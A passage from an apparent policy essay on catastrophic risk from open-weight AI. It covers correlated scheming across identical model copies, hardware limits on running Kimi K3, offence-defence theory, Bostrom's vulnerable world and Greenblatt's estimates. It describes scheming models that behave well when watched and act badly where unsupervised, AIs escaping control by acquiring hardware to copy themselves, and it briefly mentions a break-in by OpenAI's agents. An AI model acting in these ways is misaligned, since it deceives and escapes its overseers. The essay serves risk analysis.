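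Both inputs are invented, but the conclusion holds even if they change a lot. If λ is the expected number of malicious operators, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^−λ. If malice were ten times rarer, λ would be 1 and the chance would still be 63 per cent. We could be 95 per cent confident that none of the 100,000 operators is malicious only if the rate of malice were below about one in two million.

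A popular family of models could plausibly have 100,000 operators. Cumulative downloads of Chinese open-weight language models had passed 10 billion by July 2026, according to *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. One operator for every 100,000 downloads would make 100,000 operators. But that total covers many models, including small ones, and an organisation's automated systems may download the same files repeatedly. The largest models surely have far fewer people running their own copies.

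The rate of malice is harder to estimate, partly because "malicious" covers very different people. Zhang finds that developers often leave their assumptions about attackers unstated, and proposes describing attackers by technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. The ten malicious operators could include both an angry teenager with one free weekend and a patient, well-funded group. If only one in ten has what a serious attempt requires, λ falls to 1. A transformatively powerful AI would raise that fraction because it could supply much of the skill and knowledge, though money, equipment and patience would still matter.

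People also do not make these decisions entirely independently. A war or an extremist campaign can push many of them in the same direction at once, so the number could be well above or below the average. The assumption of independence does not hold at all for a scheming AI.

### When every copy has the same aim

Every unmodified copy of a model has the same weights, so if training gave one copy a hidden aim, it probably gave that aim to all of them.

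If s is the chance that training produced a scheming model, the chance that none of its copies is scheming is 1 − s, however many copies there are, because training happened once, before anyone made the copies. If each of n copies had acquired its aims separately, the chance that none was scheming would be (1 − s)^n.

If s is one in 10,000 and there are again 100,000 copies, then under independence about ten copies would be scheming, and there would almost certainly be at least one. If all copies share the same aim, there is a 99.99 per cent chance that none is scheming and a 0.01 per cent chance that all 100,000 are. The average is ten in both cases. Sharing the same weights makes it much more likely that no copy is scheming, but the bad case is much worse.

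Nobody knows the true value of s for a transformatively powerful AI. If it were one in ten, there would be a 10 per cent chance of 100,000 scheming copies. If one operator in a hundred then gave the model unsupervised access to something important, a thousand of those copies would have an opportunity to act badly. Human malice leads to few bad actions because few people want to commit them, but a scheming model's bad actions stay few only if few copies run without supervision. This is why Greenblatt also needed careful actors to hold most of the computing power.

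Copies with identical weights can behave differently because their behaviour also depends on their instructions, their tools, the material they have read and some randomness in how they generate text. Fine-tuning changes the weights and might remove a hidden aim from some copies, but an operator who doesn't know about the aim has no reason to try to remove it. A scheming model might also behave well wherever people are watching and act on its aim only where they are not. Most copies would then appear harmless even though they shared the same aim.

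The existing evidence on whether copies of a model fail together concerns ordinary flaws. Tse and colleagues warn that when many applications depend on a few open base models, one unresolved flaw can make them fail together, and failures in one can spread to others. They count the ability to game monitoring among such flaws. Use is already concentrated. According to Xinhua, by March 2026 users had made more variants of Alibaba's models than of Google's and Meta's combined. It is an inference that scheming would also be correlated across copies, but it follows quite directly from their having the same weights.

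### What it takes to run one copy

The number of operators depends on what hardware the model needs. Helm-Burger thought that a dangerous model might need no more than eight Nvidia RTX 4090s, gaming graphics cards with a combined 192 gigabytes of memory. Greenblatt agreed that monitoring hardware at this level would be far too hard, because so many people already own it. Rules strict enough to work might have to cover people's laptops.

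For a model to run at a reasonable speed, its weights need to fit in the processors' memory. Their size in bytes is the number of parameters times the number of bits per parameter, divided by eight. Developers and users can store each parameter in fewer bits, which is called quantisation and usually reduces quality somewhat.

Kimi K3 is a demanding test of Helm-Burger's claim. Moonshot introduced it in July 2026 as the world's largest open-weight system, according to Reuters' *China’s Moonshot unveils world’s largest open AI model* (2026). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* confirms the reported 2.8 trillion parameters and adds that the company trained the model to work with four-bit weights. At that precision, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes, more than seven times the memory of Helm-Burger's server. The newer Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same number of parameters. Its actual download is slightly larger,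 about 1.56 terabytes, according to *AI mở Trung Quốc đã đuổi kịp Mỹ chưa?* (2026) on the Vietnamese business site CafeF.

Smaller models come much closer to fitting. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open models, has 375 billion parameters. The table compares it with Tencent's Hy4, the Kimi models and a hypothetical model at the top of the range Greenblatt considered realistic.

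| Model | Parameters | Weights at four bits each | Multiple of 192 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon | 375 billion | 188 GB | 0.98 |
| Hy4 | 770 billion | 385 GB | 2.0 |
| Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 7.3 |
| Top of Greenblatt's range | 100 trillion | 50,000 GB | 260 |

These figures are minimums, because a running model also needs memory for the text it is processing. K2-Horizon would leave only about 4 gigabytes for everything else, so in practice it would need slightly more compression or another card.

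Kimi K3's design reduces the computation it needs, but not the storage. It is a "mixture of experts", a model divided into many specialised parts, and it uses 16 of its 896 experts and 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token. The next token may need different experts, so the whole model has to stay accessible. An operator could keep most of it on an ordinary drive, but each token would use roughly 52 gigabytes of weights. A drive that reads 10 gigabytes a second would take about five seconds per token, which is too slow for most serious work.

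Running one copy of Kimi K3 properly requires a server built for data centres. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from vLLM, a project that makes widely used software for running models, recommends eight Nvidia B300 processors or eight AMD MI355X processors. The model "can barely fit" in one B300 server, and it needs at least 16 B200s, which have less memory. Owners of older hardware can link two servers of H200 processors, which vLLM's *Kimi K3* (2026) lists as a verified set-up.

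Compressed, Kimi K3 can run on a single server with eight data-centre processors, but not on eight gaming cards. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, a version by outside developers, stores the experts in 2.5 bits per parameter and fits on a server with eight H200s. Eight RTX 4090s have 192 gigabytes of memory in total, which would hold all 2.8 trillion parameters only at about half a bit each. Helm-Burger was therefore wrong that eight RTX 4090s could run this model.

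### Whom the hardware excludes

People with a gaming computer and small groups who could afford Helm-Burger's server can't run Kimi K3 because it is too large, but governments, large companies, well-equipped universities and wealthy criminals could. Featherless AI puts the price of suitable hardware at $740,000, though this is only a rough guide because the company sells access to hosted models and benefits if ownership looks expensive. Tse and colleagues also expect well-resourced actors to pose most of the risk of malicious use of the largest open models, because running and fine-tuning them takes so much hardware and expertise.

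This does reduce the risk. If it cut the number of independent operators from 100,000 to 1,000 and one in 10,000 were still malicious, the expected number of malicious operators would fall from ten to 0.1. The chance of at least one would be about 10 per cent. But this estimate counts only people who own the hardware.

Attackers who don't own the hardware can rent it. The cloud company Hyperstack says it had Kimi K3 running on 28 July 2026, the day after Moonshot published the weights. The model was ready to answer requests eleven minutes after the software started. Northflank, another cloud company, reports that Moonshot recommends 64 or more processors for production use, but that recommendation is for businesses serving many users, and an attacker may need only one copy for a few weeks.

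A single copy can do a lot of work in that time. In vLLM's tests on 16 processors, Kimi K3 produced 118 tokens a second for one user, or about 10 million a day. Adding a program that drafts text for the model to check raised the speed to 370 tokens a second. At the price Metro Libre gives for Kimi K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's own service, 10 million tokens of output would cost about $100.

A host that sells those tokens can monitor and refuse requests. If someone instead rents a bare server and installs the model there, the cloud company can see little more than an identity, a payment and heavy processor use. Renting therefore undermines the exclusion most when cloud companies know little about their customers. Renting is still less private than owning the hardware, and it leaves records that investigators can use.

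The exclusion also weakens as smaller models improve. In 2025 Epoch AI found that a single top gaming graphics card, costing less than $2,500, could run open models that matched the best open or closed models from 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch cautioned that the real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular tests. K2-Horizon's results suggest that the trend has continued for somewhat larger machines. On Toolathlon-Verified, a test of software tool use, it came close to the closed models GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 and beat GPT-5.6 Terra, also closed. However, better closed models existed by November 2026, and K2-Horizon did less well at browsing the web.

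Greenblatt's hope for models of around 100 trillion parameters has the same weakness. Such a model would need at least 22 B300 servers, each of which can barely hold Kimi K3, and few malicious groups could buy or rent that many unnoticed. But once developers know how to build it, they or their competitors will probably find ways to get similar abilities from a smaller model. The size of the first dangerous model would therefore keep most people from using such abilities for perhaps 6 to 12 months, or somewhat longer, if the 2025 pattern holds.

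### Closed models and deterrence

Defenders of open release can reply that closed models do not rule out bad actions either. People misuse them, and someone can steal or leak their weights. When Meta shared an early Llama model with selected researchers in 2023, somebody posted the weights on a public forum within a week.

This is true, and it makes the premise less specific to open weights. Greenblatt did not say that keeping weights private prevents every bad action. The difference is that a closed developer that discovers a first attack can still respond with the bans and patches that publication rules out. A thief who keeps the weights secret adds one dangerous operator, though probably a capable and determined one. If the thief publishes them, the model is open-weight in practice, and the same reasoning applies. The risk that a deliberate release adds, its marginal risk, depends on which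 models attackers can already obtain.

Deterrence is a more serious objection, because it acts directly on the rate of malice. Many people already have the means to kill others, but very few do, partly because they fear punishment and partly because of conscience or lack of motive. If deterrence stopped nine in ten of the malicious operators in the example, λ would fall from 10 to 1. If it stopped 99 in 100, the chance of at least one attempt would be about 10 per cent.

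That would be a large improvement, but it would need to work almost perfectly. Deterrence also depends on finding the culprit. Tse and colleagues observe that developers of open models cannot trace misuse back to its source, and that anyone can remove the labels meant to identify AI-generated material. Investigators could still find attackers through purchases, messages and physical evidence, but attackers who expect to die in the attack, or who act for a government that will protect them, have less to fear from being identified.

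A record without attacks would provide only limited reassurance. Suppose 100,000 operators had a dangerous model for a year and none of them attacked anyone. If three attacks were expected in a year, there would still be a 5 per cent chance of seeing none. With 95 per cent confidence, the record would therefore rule out only yearly rates above about 3 in 100,000. It would be even weaker evidence about a stronger model that made attacks easier.

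Punishment does not directly deter a scheming AI, but it can make the AI's operator more careful. An operator who expects to be liable for damage has a reason to supervise the model and restrict its access, which reduces the number of copies with an opportunity to cause harm.

### Is loss of control mainly a laboratory problem?

Some researchers worry much less about people losing control of open models than about laboratories losing control of their own. They argue that the strongest models are closed and will stay ahead, so dangerous behaviour should appear first inside a laboratory, where trained people are looking for it. Those people would warn everyone else, and developers or governments would stop the publication of comparable models.

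A laboratory will probably be the first to build an AI capable of escaping human control and to run many copies of it on a large amount of hardware, so researchers with limited time have good reason to study that case first. But a warning from that case would protect people from open models only if the laboratory notices the behaviour and reports it, other developers or governments believe the report, and every capable developer holds back. If each of these four steps had an independent 80 per cent chance of success, all four would succeed only about 41 per cent of the time.

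There is little reason to assume each step is even that likely. Laboratories have commercial reasons to keep quiet about problems in unreleased models. Researchers disagree about what would count as proof of scheming, and some experiments have alarmed only some of them. Even if all other developers hold back, one that publishes anyway can undo the effect of their restraint.

They would also have to act quickly, since open models trail closed ones by only about four to six months on Epoch AI's general index and slightly longer in cybersecurity. A laboratory may gain time by keeping its best model private for longer, but this helps outsiders only if the laboratory tells them what it has found.

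A warning can even come after the weights are public. In early 2025, researchers showed that training on about 1,000 worked examples could teach an existing language model to reason through problems at length. People could apply the technique to models published before it was known, such as Meta's Llama 3 405B, released in July 2024. A newly discovered way to draw out dangerous abilities may likewise work on models that are already on thousands of computers.

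The laboratory's experience with closed models is also a better guide to the abilities of later open models than to their aims. If a closed model can carry out a long cyberattack, an open one will probably be able to do so some months later. But scheming depends on how a particular model was trained, so finding no sign of it in a closed model is weak evidence about an open model that another company trained with different data and methods.

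Concordia AI and Z.AI left loss of control out of the framework they published in November 2026, citing a lack of "substantial evidence" that open release worsens it. Tse and colleagues promise to add it if such evidence appears. Z.AI publishes open models and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the claim may describe the evidence accurately, since nobody has shown that open models escape human control more often than closed ones.

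Other parts of the same framework give reasons to expect that they might. Tse and colleagues list a model's own misalignment among the dangers that open weights increase. They recommend treating an open model as dangerous at a lower capability level than a closed one, because its developer cannot control how people deploy it. The evidence they are waiting for is also hard to collect, because developers cannot monitor released copies. An operator who fails to supervise a scheming model may never notice what it did, and has no obligation to tell the developer.

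## How the offence-defence balance decides whether a few bad actions are catastrophic

Greenblatt's second premise is that when a transformatively powerful AI becomes public, the offence-defence balance decides whether a few bad actions are catastrophic. Societies already withstand bombings and computer break-ins every year, terrible as these are for the victims, and twenty more attacks of that size would not be a catastrophe. But twenty attempts at something that could kill a large part of humanity might be, even if nearly all of them failed.

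### Cost, success and time

The term "offence-defence balance" comes from international relations, where scholars asked whether inventions such as the machine gun made it easier to invade a country or to defend one. It generally means the relative ease of attack and defence, but people use it for at least three different quantities.

The offence-defence balance can mean the relative cost of attack and defence. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) quotes a definition under which the balance is 3 to 1 if an attacker must spend $3 million to defeat a defender who spent $1 million. The phrase can also mean the share of attacks that succeed when each side spends a given amount, or the time defenders need to adapt to a new kind of attack.

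One of these quantities can favour the attacker while another favours the defender. Fraudulent emails cost almost nothing to send, but almost all of them fail. Developers may repair a flaw in a widely used program in a day, but the flaw may persist for years because some users never install the repair.

Garfinkel and Dafoe put the first two quantities into mathematical form. Let A be the attacker's investment, D the defender's, and F(A, D) the success the attacker can expect. To measure relative cost, they choose a level of success S* and divide the defender's investment by the smallest attacking investment that achieves it:

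D / min{A : F(A, D) = S*}

A higher value means an easier attack. The measure of success instead fixes the ratio between the two investments and calculates F. Both values can change as D grows, so a balance that favours attackers when both sides spend little may favour defenders when both spend a lot.

Neither measure includes time. Garfinkel and Dafoe acknowledge that in their general model, each side applies its whole investment at once, in a single round. This omission is serious for a newly published AI because attackers can start using it on the first day, while defenders may have to rebuild systems that millions of people rely on.

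The offence-defence balance also varies with the kind of attack and the kind of target. The same model might help defenders more than attackers when the target is a web browser, but help attackers more when it is a water treatment plant, so nobody can say in general whether AI favours offence. The answer depends on both the model and society's resilience, which Tse and colleagues count among the four things that determine how much harm to expect from an open release.

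### Harms that add up and harms that spread

Some harms become catastrophic only by adding up over many attacks. If each successful attack kills 100 people, killing a billion takes ten million successful attacks, so a small or moderate number cannot come close.

Other harms, such as a contagious disease or a computer worm, spread by themselves once somebody starts them. Suppose each case leads on average to r further cases. If r is 0.9, one case produces about 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 cases in total and the outbreak dies out. If r is 2, the thirtieth round of spread alone would add 2^30 (about a billion) new cases, unless there were too few victims left to infect. Defenders do not have to prevent every case, but they have to push r below 1 before the outbreak grows too large.

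The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses two thought experiments in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) to show that the effort an attack takes is not enough to judge how dangerous it is. In one, five semi-skilled people could build a single small nuclear bomb in a year. Terrorists would become much more dangerous, but the great majority of cities might well survive. In the other, the same team could use the same year to produce a biological agent that kills billions after a single release. Bostrom thinks civilisation would then probably last only a few years.

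Harms that are not catastrophic individually can still add up to a catastrophe if they are easy enough to cause. Bostrom imagines a world in which an average person can make a hydrogen bomb. Hundreds of people might each destroy a city, although none could destroy civilisation alone. Greenblatt's phrase "small to moderate" excludes this case, provided that something limits the number of attempts. The remaining danger comes from actions that need to succeed only once to cause a catastrophe.

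If an AI escapes its operator's control but can only damage the systems it already has access to, its harm is limited. The harm spreads if the AI can obtain the money and hardware to run more copies of itself, which then do the same.

### How unlikely success has to be

If one success is enough, the chance of catastrophe from n independent attempts, each with a chance p of succeeding, is

1 − (1 − p)^n

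If 20 independent attempts each have a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18 per cent. To keep that below 1 per cent, defenders would have to reduce the chance for each attempt to about 0.05 per cent, or one in 2,000. The table shows how the overall chance changes with the number of attempts and the chance that each succeeds.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | 5 attempts | 20 attempts | 100 attempts |
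|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.05% | 0.25% | 1.0% | 4.9% |

As long as the total risk is small, it is roughly n × p, the number of attempts times the chance that each one succeeds. Halving the number of attempts therefore reduces the risk about as much as halving the chance of success. The effects of discouraging attackers and protecting their targets also multiply, so if each cuts its own factor to a tenth, the risk falls to about a hundredth.

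Nobody is likely to know p, the probability that an attack succeeds, accurately enough to rely on it. Without a theory of why attacks fail, it would take about 6,000 failed attempts in a row to show with 95 per cent confidence that p is below 0.05 per cent. Confidence has to come from understanding the defence, for example from knowing that an attacker cannot obtain a necessary material.

Attempts may also fail or succeed together. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that society has a weakness that lets one attempt in ten succeed, and a 90 per cent chance that no attempt can succeed. The average chance for each attempt is still 1 per cent. If the weakness exists, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 88 per cent, so the overall chance is 0.1 × 88, or about 9 per cent, which is half the earlier figure. Finding out whether the weakness exists before any attacker does would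 then be very valuable. Failed attempts can also change p, because later attackers learn from them, as do defenders who notice them.

### When both sides have the same tool

Publishing a model gives it to both attackers and defenders, but the effects need not cancel out. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that increasing both sides' investment by the same proportion can favour either side.

One of their examples is the search for "zero days", flaws in software that its developers and users don't yet know about. Suppose the software has N flaws, and each unit of effort finds one flaw at random. If the attacker and the defender search independently and no new flaws appear, the number of flaws that only the attacker finds is on average

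min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The table applies this to a program with 100 flaws. The third column shows how much effort an attacker needs to find, on average, one flaw that the defender has missed.

| Defender's effort | Flaws only the attacker finds, if both make equal effort | Attacker's effort for one such flaw | Defender's effort per unit of attacker's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1.1 | 9 |
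| 50 | 25 | 2 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| 99 | about 1 | 100 | about 1 |

At first, more searching by both sides helps the attacker, because each side tends to find different flaws. Once each side finds more than half of the flaws, further searching helps the defender, because fewer remain for it to miss. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. They also find it in a model of ground invasions, where a larger defending army can leave fewer gaps along a border.

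When the concern is a small number of bad actions, the effort an attacker needs to find a single flaw matters more than which side would win if both made equal effort. A malicious operator with one copy of a model does not have to match the effort of every software company. In this example, a defender must work nine times as hard to find 90 per cent of the flaws as an attacker must to find the one they need.

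Garfinkel and Dafoe name four conditions that together are enough to produce the pattern. Attacks must almost always fail at any point the defender has fully covered. The defender must be able to cover every point with enough investment. Lower investment must leave gaps that an attacker can exploit. The attack as a whole must do little damage if it fails everywhere and real damage if it succeeds anywhere.

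Missile defence probably fails the second condition. If a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and each interceptor works 90 per cent of the time, an average of one missile gets through in a salvo of 10, and 100 in a salvo of 1,000. Adding interceptors does not eventually stop every missile, because they get in one another's way, so the attacker's advantage keeps growing as both sides fire more. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work. Whether these resemble attacks on software or missile attacks depends on whether a society can protect nearly everybody, which is harder to imagine than finding nearly every flaw in a program.

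The software model understates the risk to defenders because it treats a flaw as harmless once they have found it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security, points out that critical infrastructure can run with known flaws for years or even decades, because operators cannot interrupt the service to install a repair or the company that wrote the software no longer exists. A defender in that position could find all 100 flaws and still be exposed to many of them.

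The model also assumes that attackers and defenders search independently, which understates the defender's chances. Two people who run the same AI on the same program will probably find many of the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe calculate that this overlap favours the defender, because the defender can repair every flaw that both sides find. In this respect, giving everyone the same open-weight AI might be safer than attackers having different tools, but only for defenders who do search and who promptly install their repairs.

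### Whom publication helps

People were already debating who gains from publication in February 2019, when OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, a language model it feared people would use to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics replied that malicious people would build their own versions anyway and that defenders need to study a threat to prepare for it.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that these critics borrowed their reasoning from computer security, where it often works. A programmer can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Other fields lack some or all of these advantages; there is no vaccine for HIV, for example. In 2003, a researcher published a method for working out a building's master key from an ordinary one, and the only complete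 remedy was to stop using master keys. A blueprint for a uranium centrifuge would help a country build a bomb but would not help anyone design a better bunker.

Shevlane and Dafoe turn these contrasts into a set of questions. They ask whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, and whether attackers have the skill and resources to apply it. They ask the same about defenders, and also how many people would work on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how difficult it would be to get everyone to adopt it.

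The people who gain most from a publication can use what it contains but could not have produced it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Goldilocks zone". For model weights, they single out people who cannot afford to train a model. A powerful state that could train its own model might gain little from a published one, and someone who cannot run the model also gains little, at least directly. Many companies, universities, criminal groups and smaller governments fall between these two cases.

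Defenders, like attackers, vary in how much they gain from an open model. A large technology company that already pays for a better closed model may gain little, while a hospital or a small software project may gain a lot. Releasing weights therefore helps defence most where defenders lack access to closed models, or where a closed model's safeguards hinder their work, as happened to Hugging Face during the break-in by OpenAI's agents.

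Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publication does in computer security. One of their reasons is that AI can exploit ordinary social habits. Criminals had already used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone. The fraud relied on people recognising one another by voice, a habit that nobody can patch and few would want to change.

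A defender of open weights could object that this analysis concerns knowledge, while a modern model can also do work. A centrifuge blueprint doesn't help anyone build a bunker, but a model that can find a software flaw can often write the repair, test it and explain it to the owner. This is a good objection about designing defences, but it is weaker against the last of Shevlane and Dafoe's questions, because somebody still has to shut down a power station to install the patches a model writes for it.

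Unlike an attacker, a careless operator of a scheming model doesn't want the harm. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that much of their framework still applies to such unintended harms, with the important difference that the developer can fix the technology itself before publishing it. For scheming, that would mean establishing that the model is safe before release, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

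Hendrycks and colleagues propose that a dual-use technology should spread widely if it favours defence, and that governments should limit its spread if it favours offence and the harm could be catastrophic. If it favours offence but the harm stays local, they consider the matter debatable. They judge that attackers have the advantage in biotechnology and critical infrastructure, because cures take longer to develop than threats and an attacker needs only one gap.

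The rule is difficult to apply to a general-purpose model, which may favour defence in one field and offence in another. If a single catastrophic use is enough to justify restrictions, the rule could require them for any sufficiently capable model, whatever its benefits elsewhere. A developer could avoid the restrictions only by removing the one dangerous ability or waiting until society has a defence against it.

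### Preparation time

Open models trail closed ones by four to six months, but this lag helps only if defenders use it, for instance to search for weaknesses with the closed model. Someone has to notice the new ability and warn the people at risk, who then have to develop a defence, pay for it and put it in place. Let T be the time this takes, counted from the first closed model with the ability, and let L be the lag. If T is longer than L, attackers with the open model have a period of T − L before the defence is complete.

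Suppose defenders need 18 months to prepare and the open model arrives after five. Attackers then have 13 months before the defence is ready. If they make 20 attempts a year, each with a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, the total risk over that period is about 20 per cent. Delaying the release by another five months reduces it to about 12 per cent. If defenders could instead prepare in six months, the risk would be less than 2 per cent even without a delay.

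These figures are based on the assumptions that attackers lack the capability before the release and that attacks become impossible once the defence is in place. The second assumption is optimistic. The figures also cover only one capability, and a stronger model may introduce another before defenders have dealt with the first.

There may be no defence. Bostrom says a vulnerability opens when a dangerous technique becomes available and closes when people can afford to stop it from causing unacceptable damage. If no such protection is possible, the vulnerability is permanent unless the technology disappears, and preparation time only postpones the danger. With 20 attempts a year, each with a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success within ten years would be about 87 per cent.

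### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of those drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people can't put it back once they have drawn it. The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball.

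Bostrom's more exact hypothesis is that if technology continues to develop, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition resembles the present world and has three features. States cannot reliably prevent individuals or small groups from committing illegal acts. The world has no reliable means of solving global coordination problems. And people's motives vary so widely that a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

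Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. The first threshold is 1.2 billion deaths in a population of about eight billion, which is close to the billion in Greenblatt's estimates.

The hypothesis gives Greenblatt's premise limited support. It explains how a handful of malicious people could be harmless for centuries and become intolerable after one discovery, even if people are no more malicious than before. It is not evidence that an AI model is such a discovery or would lead to one. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

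Critics can also question the remedy. Bostrom concludes that a general ability to survive black balls would require far more preventive policing and global governance, possibly including constant surveillance of everyone. Governments could abuse those powers, perhaps for a long time. Someone who accepts the hypothesis could therefore still prefer narrower protections, which Bostrom recognises as a partial answer. Restricting access to some laboratory equipment, or keeping attackers out of laboratories as Greenblatt suggests, would be much less intrusive than watching everybody.

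### Can the well-behaved majority defend everyone?

A more hopeful argument relies on most resources belonging to people who don't want a catastrophe. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Paul Christiano, 2019) considers a world in which people control 99 per cent of resources and unaligned AIs control 1 per cent. If people have equally capable AIs working for them, they can copy any strategy the unaligned AIs use to gain influence, so they should keep about 99 per cent of the influence over the long-term future. The name comes from proofs in game theory that depend on one player using the other's winning strategy.

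For open weights, this would mean that malicious operators and rogue AIs can't gain much as long as they remain a small minority. But the majority needs AIs that really work for it, and if the published model is scheming, the majority's copies are scheming too. Careful operators could still use control measures to get useful work out of them, but the work would be slower and less reliable than that of an AI they could trust.

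Copying also fails if some players mind a shared disaster less than others do. Wei Dai demonstrates this with a small game in *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists*. Player A values its own victory at 3, B's victory at 2 and a loss for both at 0. Player B values its own victory at 3 and everything else at 0. A moves first and can surrender, pass or press a button that gives A a 60 per cent chance of winning and otherwise makes both lose. If A passes, B has the same options. If both pass, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning.

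B would rather press the button than pass, because 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 is more than 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. A can foresee this. Pressing first is worth 1.8 to A, passing is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and surrendering is worth 2. So A surrenders, although it has the same options as B and moves first. A could copy B's strategy, but it cares too much about what happens if both lose.

This result depends on the numbers, but it shows that strategy-stealing relies on one side's gain always being the other's loss. A catastrophe that kills a billion people is a loss for almost everyone, and somebody who doesn't mind it can make threats that others can't credibly make in return. A group with 1 per cent of resources may therefore have much more than 1 per cent of the influence.

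In the 2022 essay *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, doubts that well-behaved AGIs (artificial general intelligences, roughly AIs with the full range of human abilities) would be enough to save people from a rogue one. Defenders want to preserve a working society and accept legal and moral limits, while a rogue AI has no such constraints, and destruction may be easier than protection.

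His case is weaker if the rogue AI still depends on that society. It needs electricity, replacement chips and people to maintain its machines, so an attack that destroyed all of these would destroy the AI too, unless it could run an industrial economy by itself. Defenders also begin with most of the resources and can strengthen their position in advance. These advantages would matter less against an AI or a person that does not care about surviving.

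### The case that the balance rarely changes

Some writers think fears of a sudden shift towards offence are generally mistaken. In *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, Tabarrok (2023) starts from the debate over whether AI will help people make biological weapons more than it helps them make vaccines. He argues partly from historical death rates from conflict, which show no clear long-run trend despite centuries of new weapons. If better weapons usually gave attackers a lasting advantage, one might expect those rates to have risen steadily.

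In *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, Cullen O'Keefe agrees that the lack of a trend in conflict deaths hints at an interesting kind of stability, but argues that deaths don't measure the offence-defence balance because they also depend on how often people choose to fight. Nuclear weapons made it much easier to destroy a city, yet no one has used them in war since 1945. Deaths could therefore stay flat while the potential for destruction grows. O'Keefe also agrees with others that the logarithmic scale on the graph of death rates makes them look steadier than they were.

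The essay *a theory of equilibrium in the offense defense balance* compares such fears to predictions that the world would collapse when oil production peaked. When oil becomes expensive, people look for more of it, use less and develop alternatives. The comparison suggests that when attacks become easier, potential victims have a stronger reason to pay for protection.

That mechanism probably explains much of the stability Tabarrok describes, and it is a good reason to doubt that every new ability of open models will lead to disaster. But it works through repeated losses. A bank that loses money to hackers improves its security and stays in business. It is much less reassuring for a harm so large that society could not recover from the first case, or one that spreads faster than people can respond. History contains no example of small groups having a civilisation-ending weapon, so it is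 weak evidence about that possibility either way.

### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt guessed that the chance of losing control or of more than a billion deaths is about 80 per cent if the published AI is scheming, and about 20 per cent if a "magic solution" lets anyone avoid egregious misalignment.

Greenblatt attributes the difference of 60 percentage points to misalignment. This includes both the risk that the published model schemes and the risk that a well-behaved model helps to build a scheming successor, because the solution he imagines would keep working for ever more capable AIs. Preventing scheming in one release alone would therefore reduce the risk by less than 60 percentage points. His estimates for intermediate cases fall between the two figures.

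The remaining 20 per cent covers what people could do with an obedient AI, including deliberate mass killing and an attempt to seize power. Alignment cannot prevent such misuse, because the AI is already doing what its operator wants. The 20 per cent may also include milder forms of misalignment and wars that start because AI has upset the balance of power between states.

The formula for repeated attempts can illustrate the two numbers, though Greenblatt did not derive them that way. A total chance of 20 per cent corresponds to 20 independent attempts with a 1.1 per cent chance each, or to five attempts with a 4.4 per cent chance each. At 1.1 per cent each, reaching 80 per cent would take about 144 attempts. A scheming model could therefore reach 80 per cent by acting badly in more places, even if each attempt were no more dangerous than a malicious person's.

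The overall risk from publishing a powerful model depends on how likely the model is to be scheming, since the 80 per cent estimate applies only if it is. If that chance were 10 per cent, and we optimistically used the 20 per cent estimate for all other cases, the overall risk would be 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 20 = 26 per cent. With an even chance of scheming, it would be 50 per cent.

The estimates also don't measure how much of the danger comes from publication. A transformatively powerful, scheming AI would be dangerous inside a laboratory as well, and Greenblatt gave no figure for that case in the exchange. His 80 per cent is the total risk in one especially bad scenario, so it is compatible with Tse and colleagues' finding that there is no substantial evidence that releasing a model openly, rather than keeping it closed, worsens the risk of losing control.

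All of these numbers are Greenblatt's guesses from 2024, and he presented them as such. Helm-Burger's greater worry about biology would suggest a figure above 20 per cent even for an aligned AI, while Tabarrok's argument suggests a lower one. Later forecasts offer little basis for correcting Greenblatt's, because estimates of AI catastrophe rarely specify that the weights are public and the model is scheming. The 20 per cent is the easier of the two to test, because it depends largely on how far an obedient AI would lower the cost of particular attacks and how quickly defenders could respond.

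## Biological weapons

Biology is the field where a few bad actions seem most likely to cause a catastrophe, because a contagious disease spreads on its own once released. Helm-Burger claimed that a bad actor with a fine-tuned open-weight model could kill billions of people for less than $100,000. Greenblatt thought the danger would depend on whether transformatively powerful AIs could create biological weapons without much computing power or very skilled human labour.

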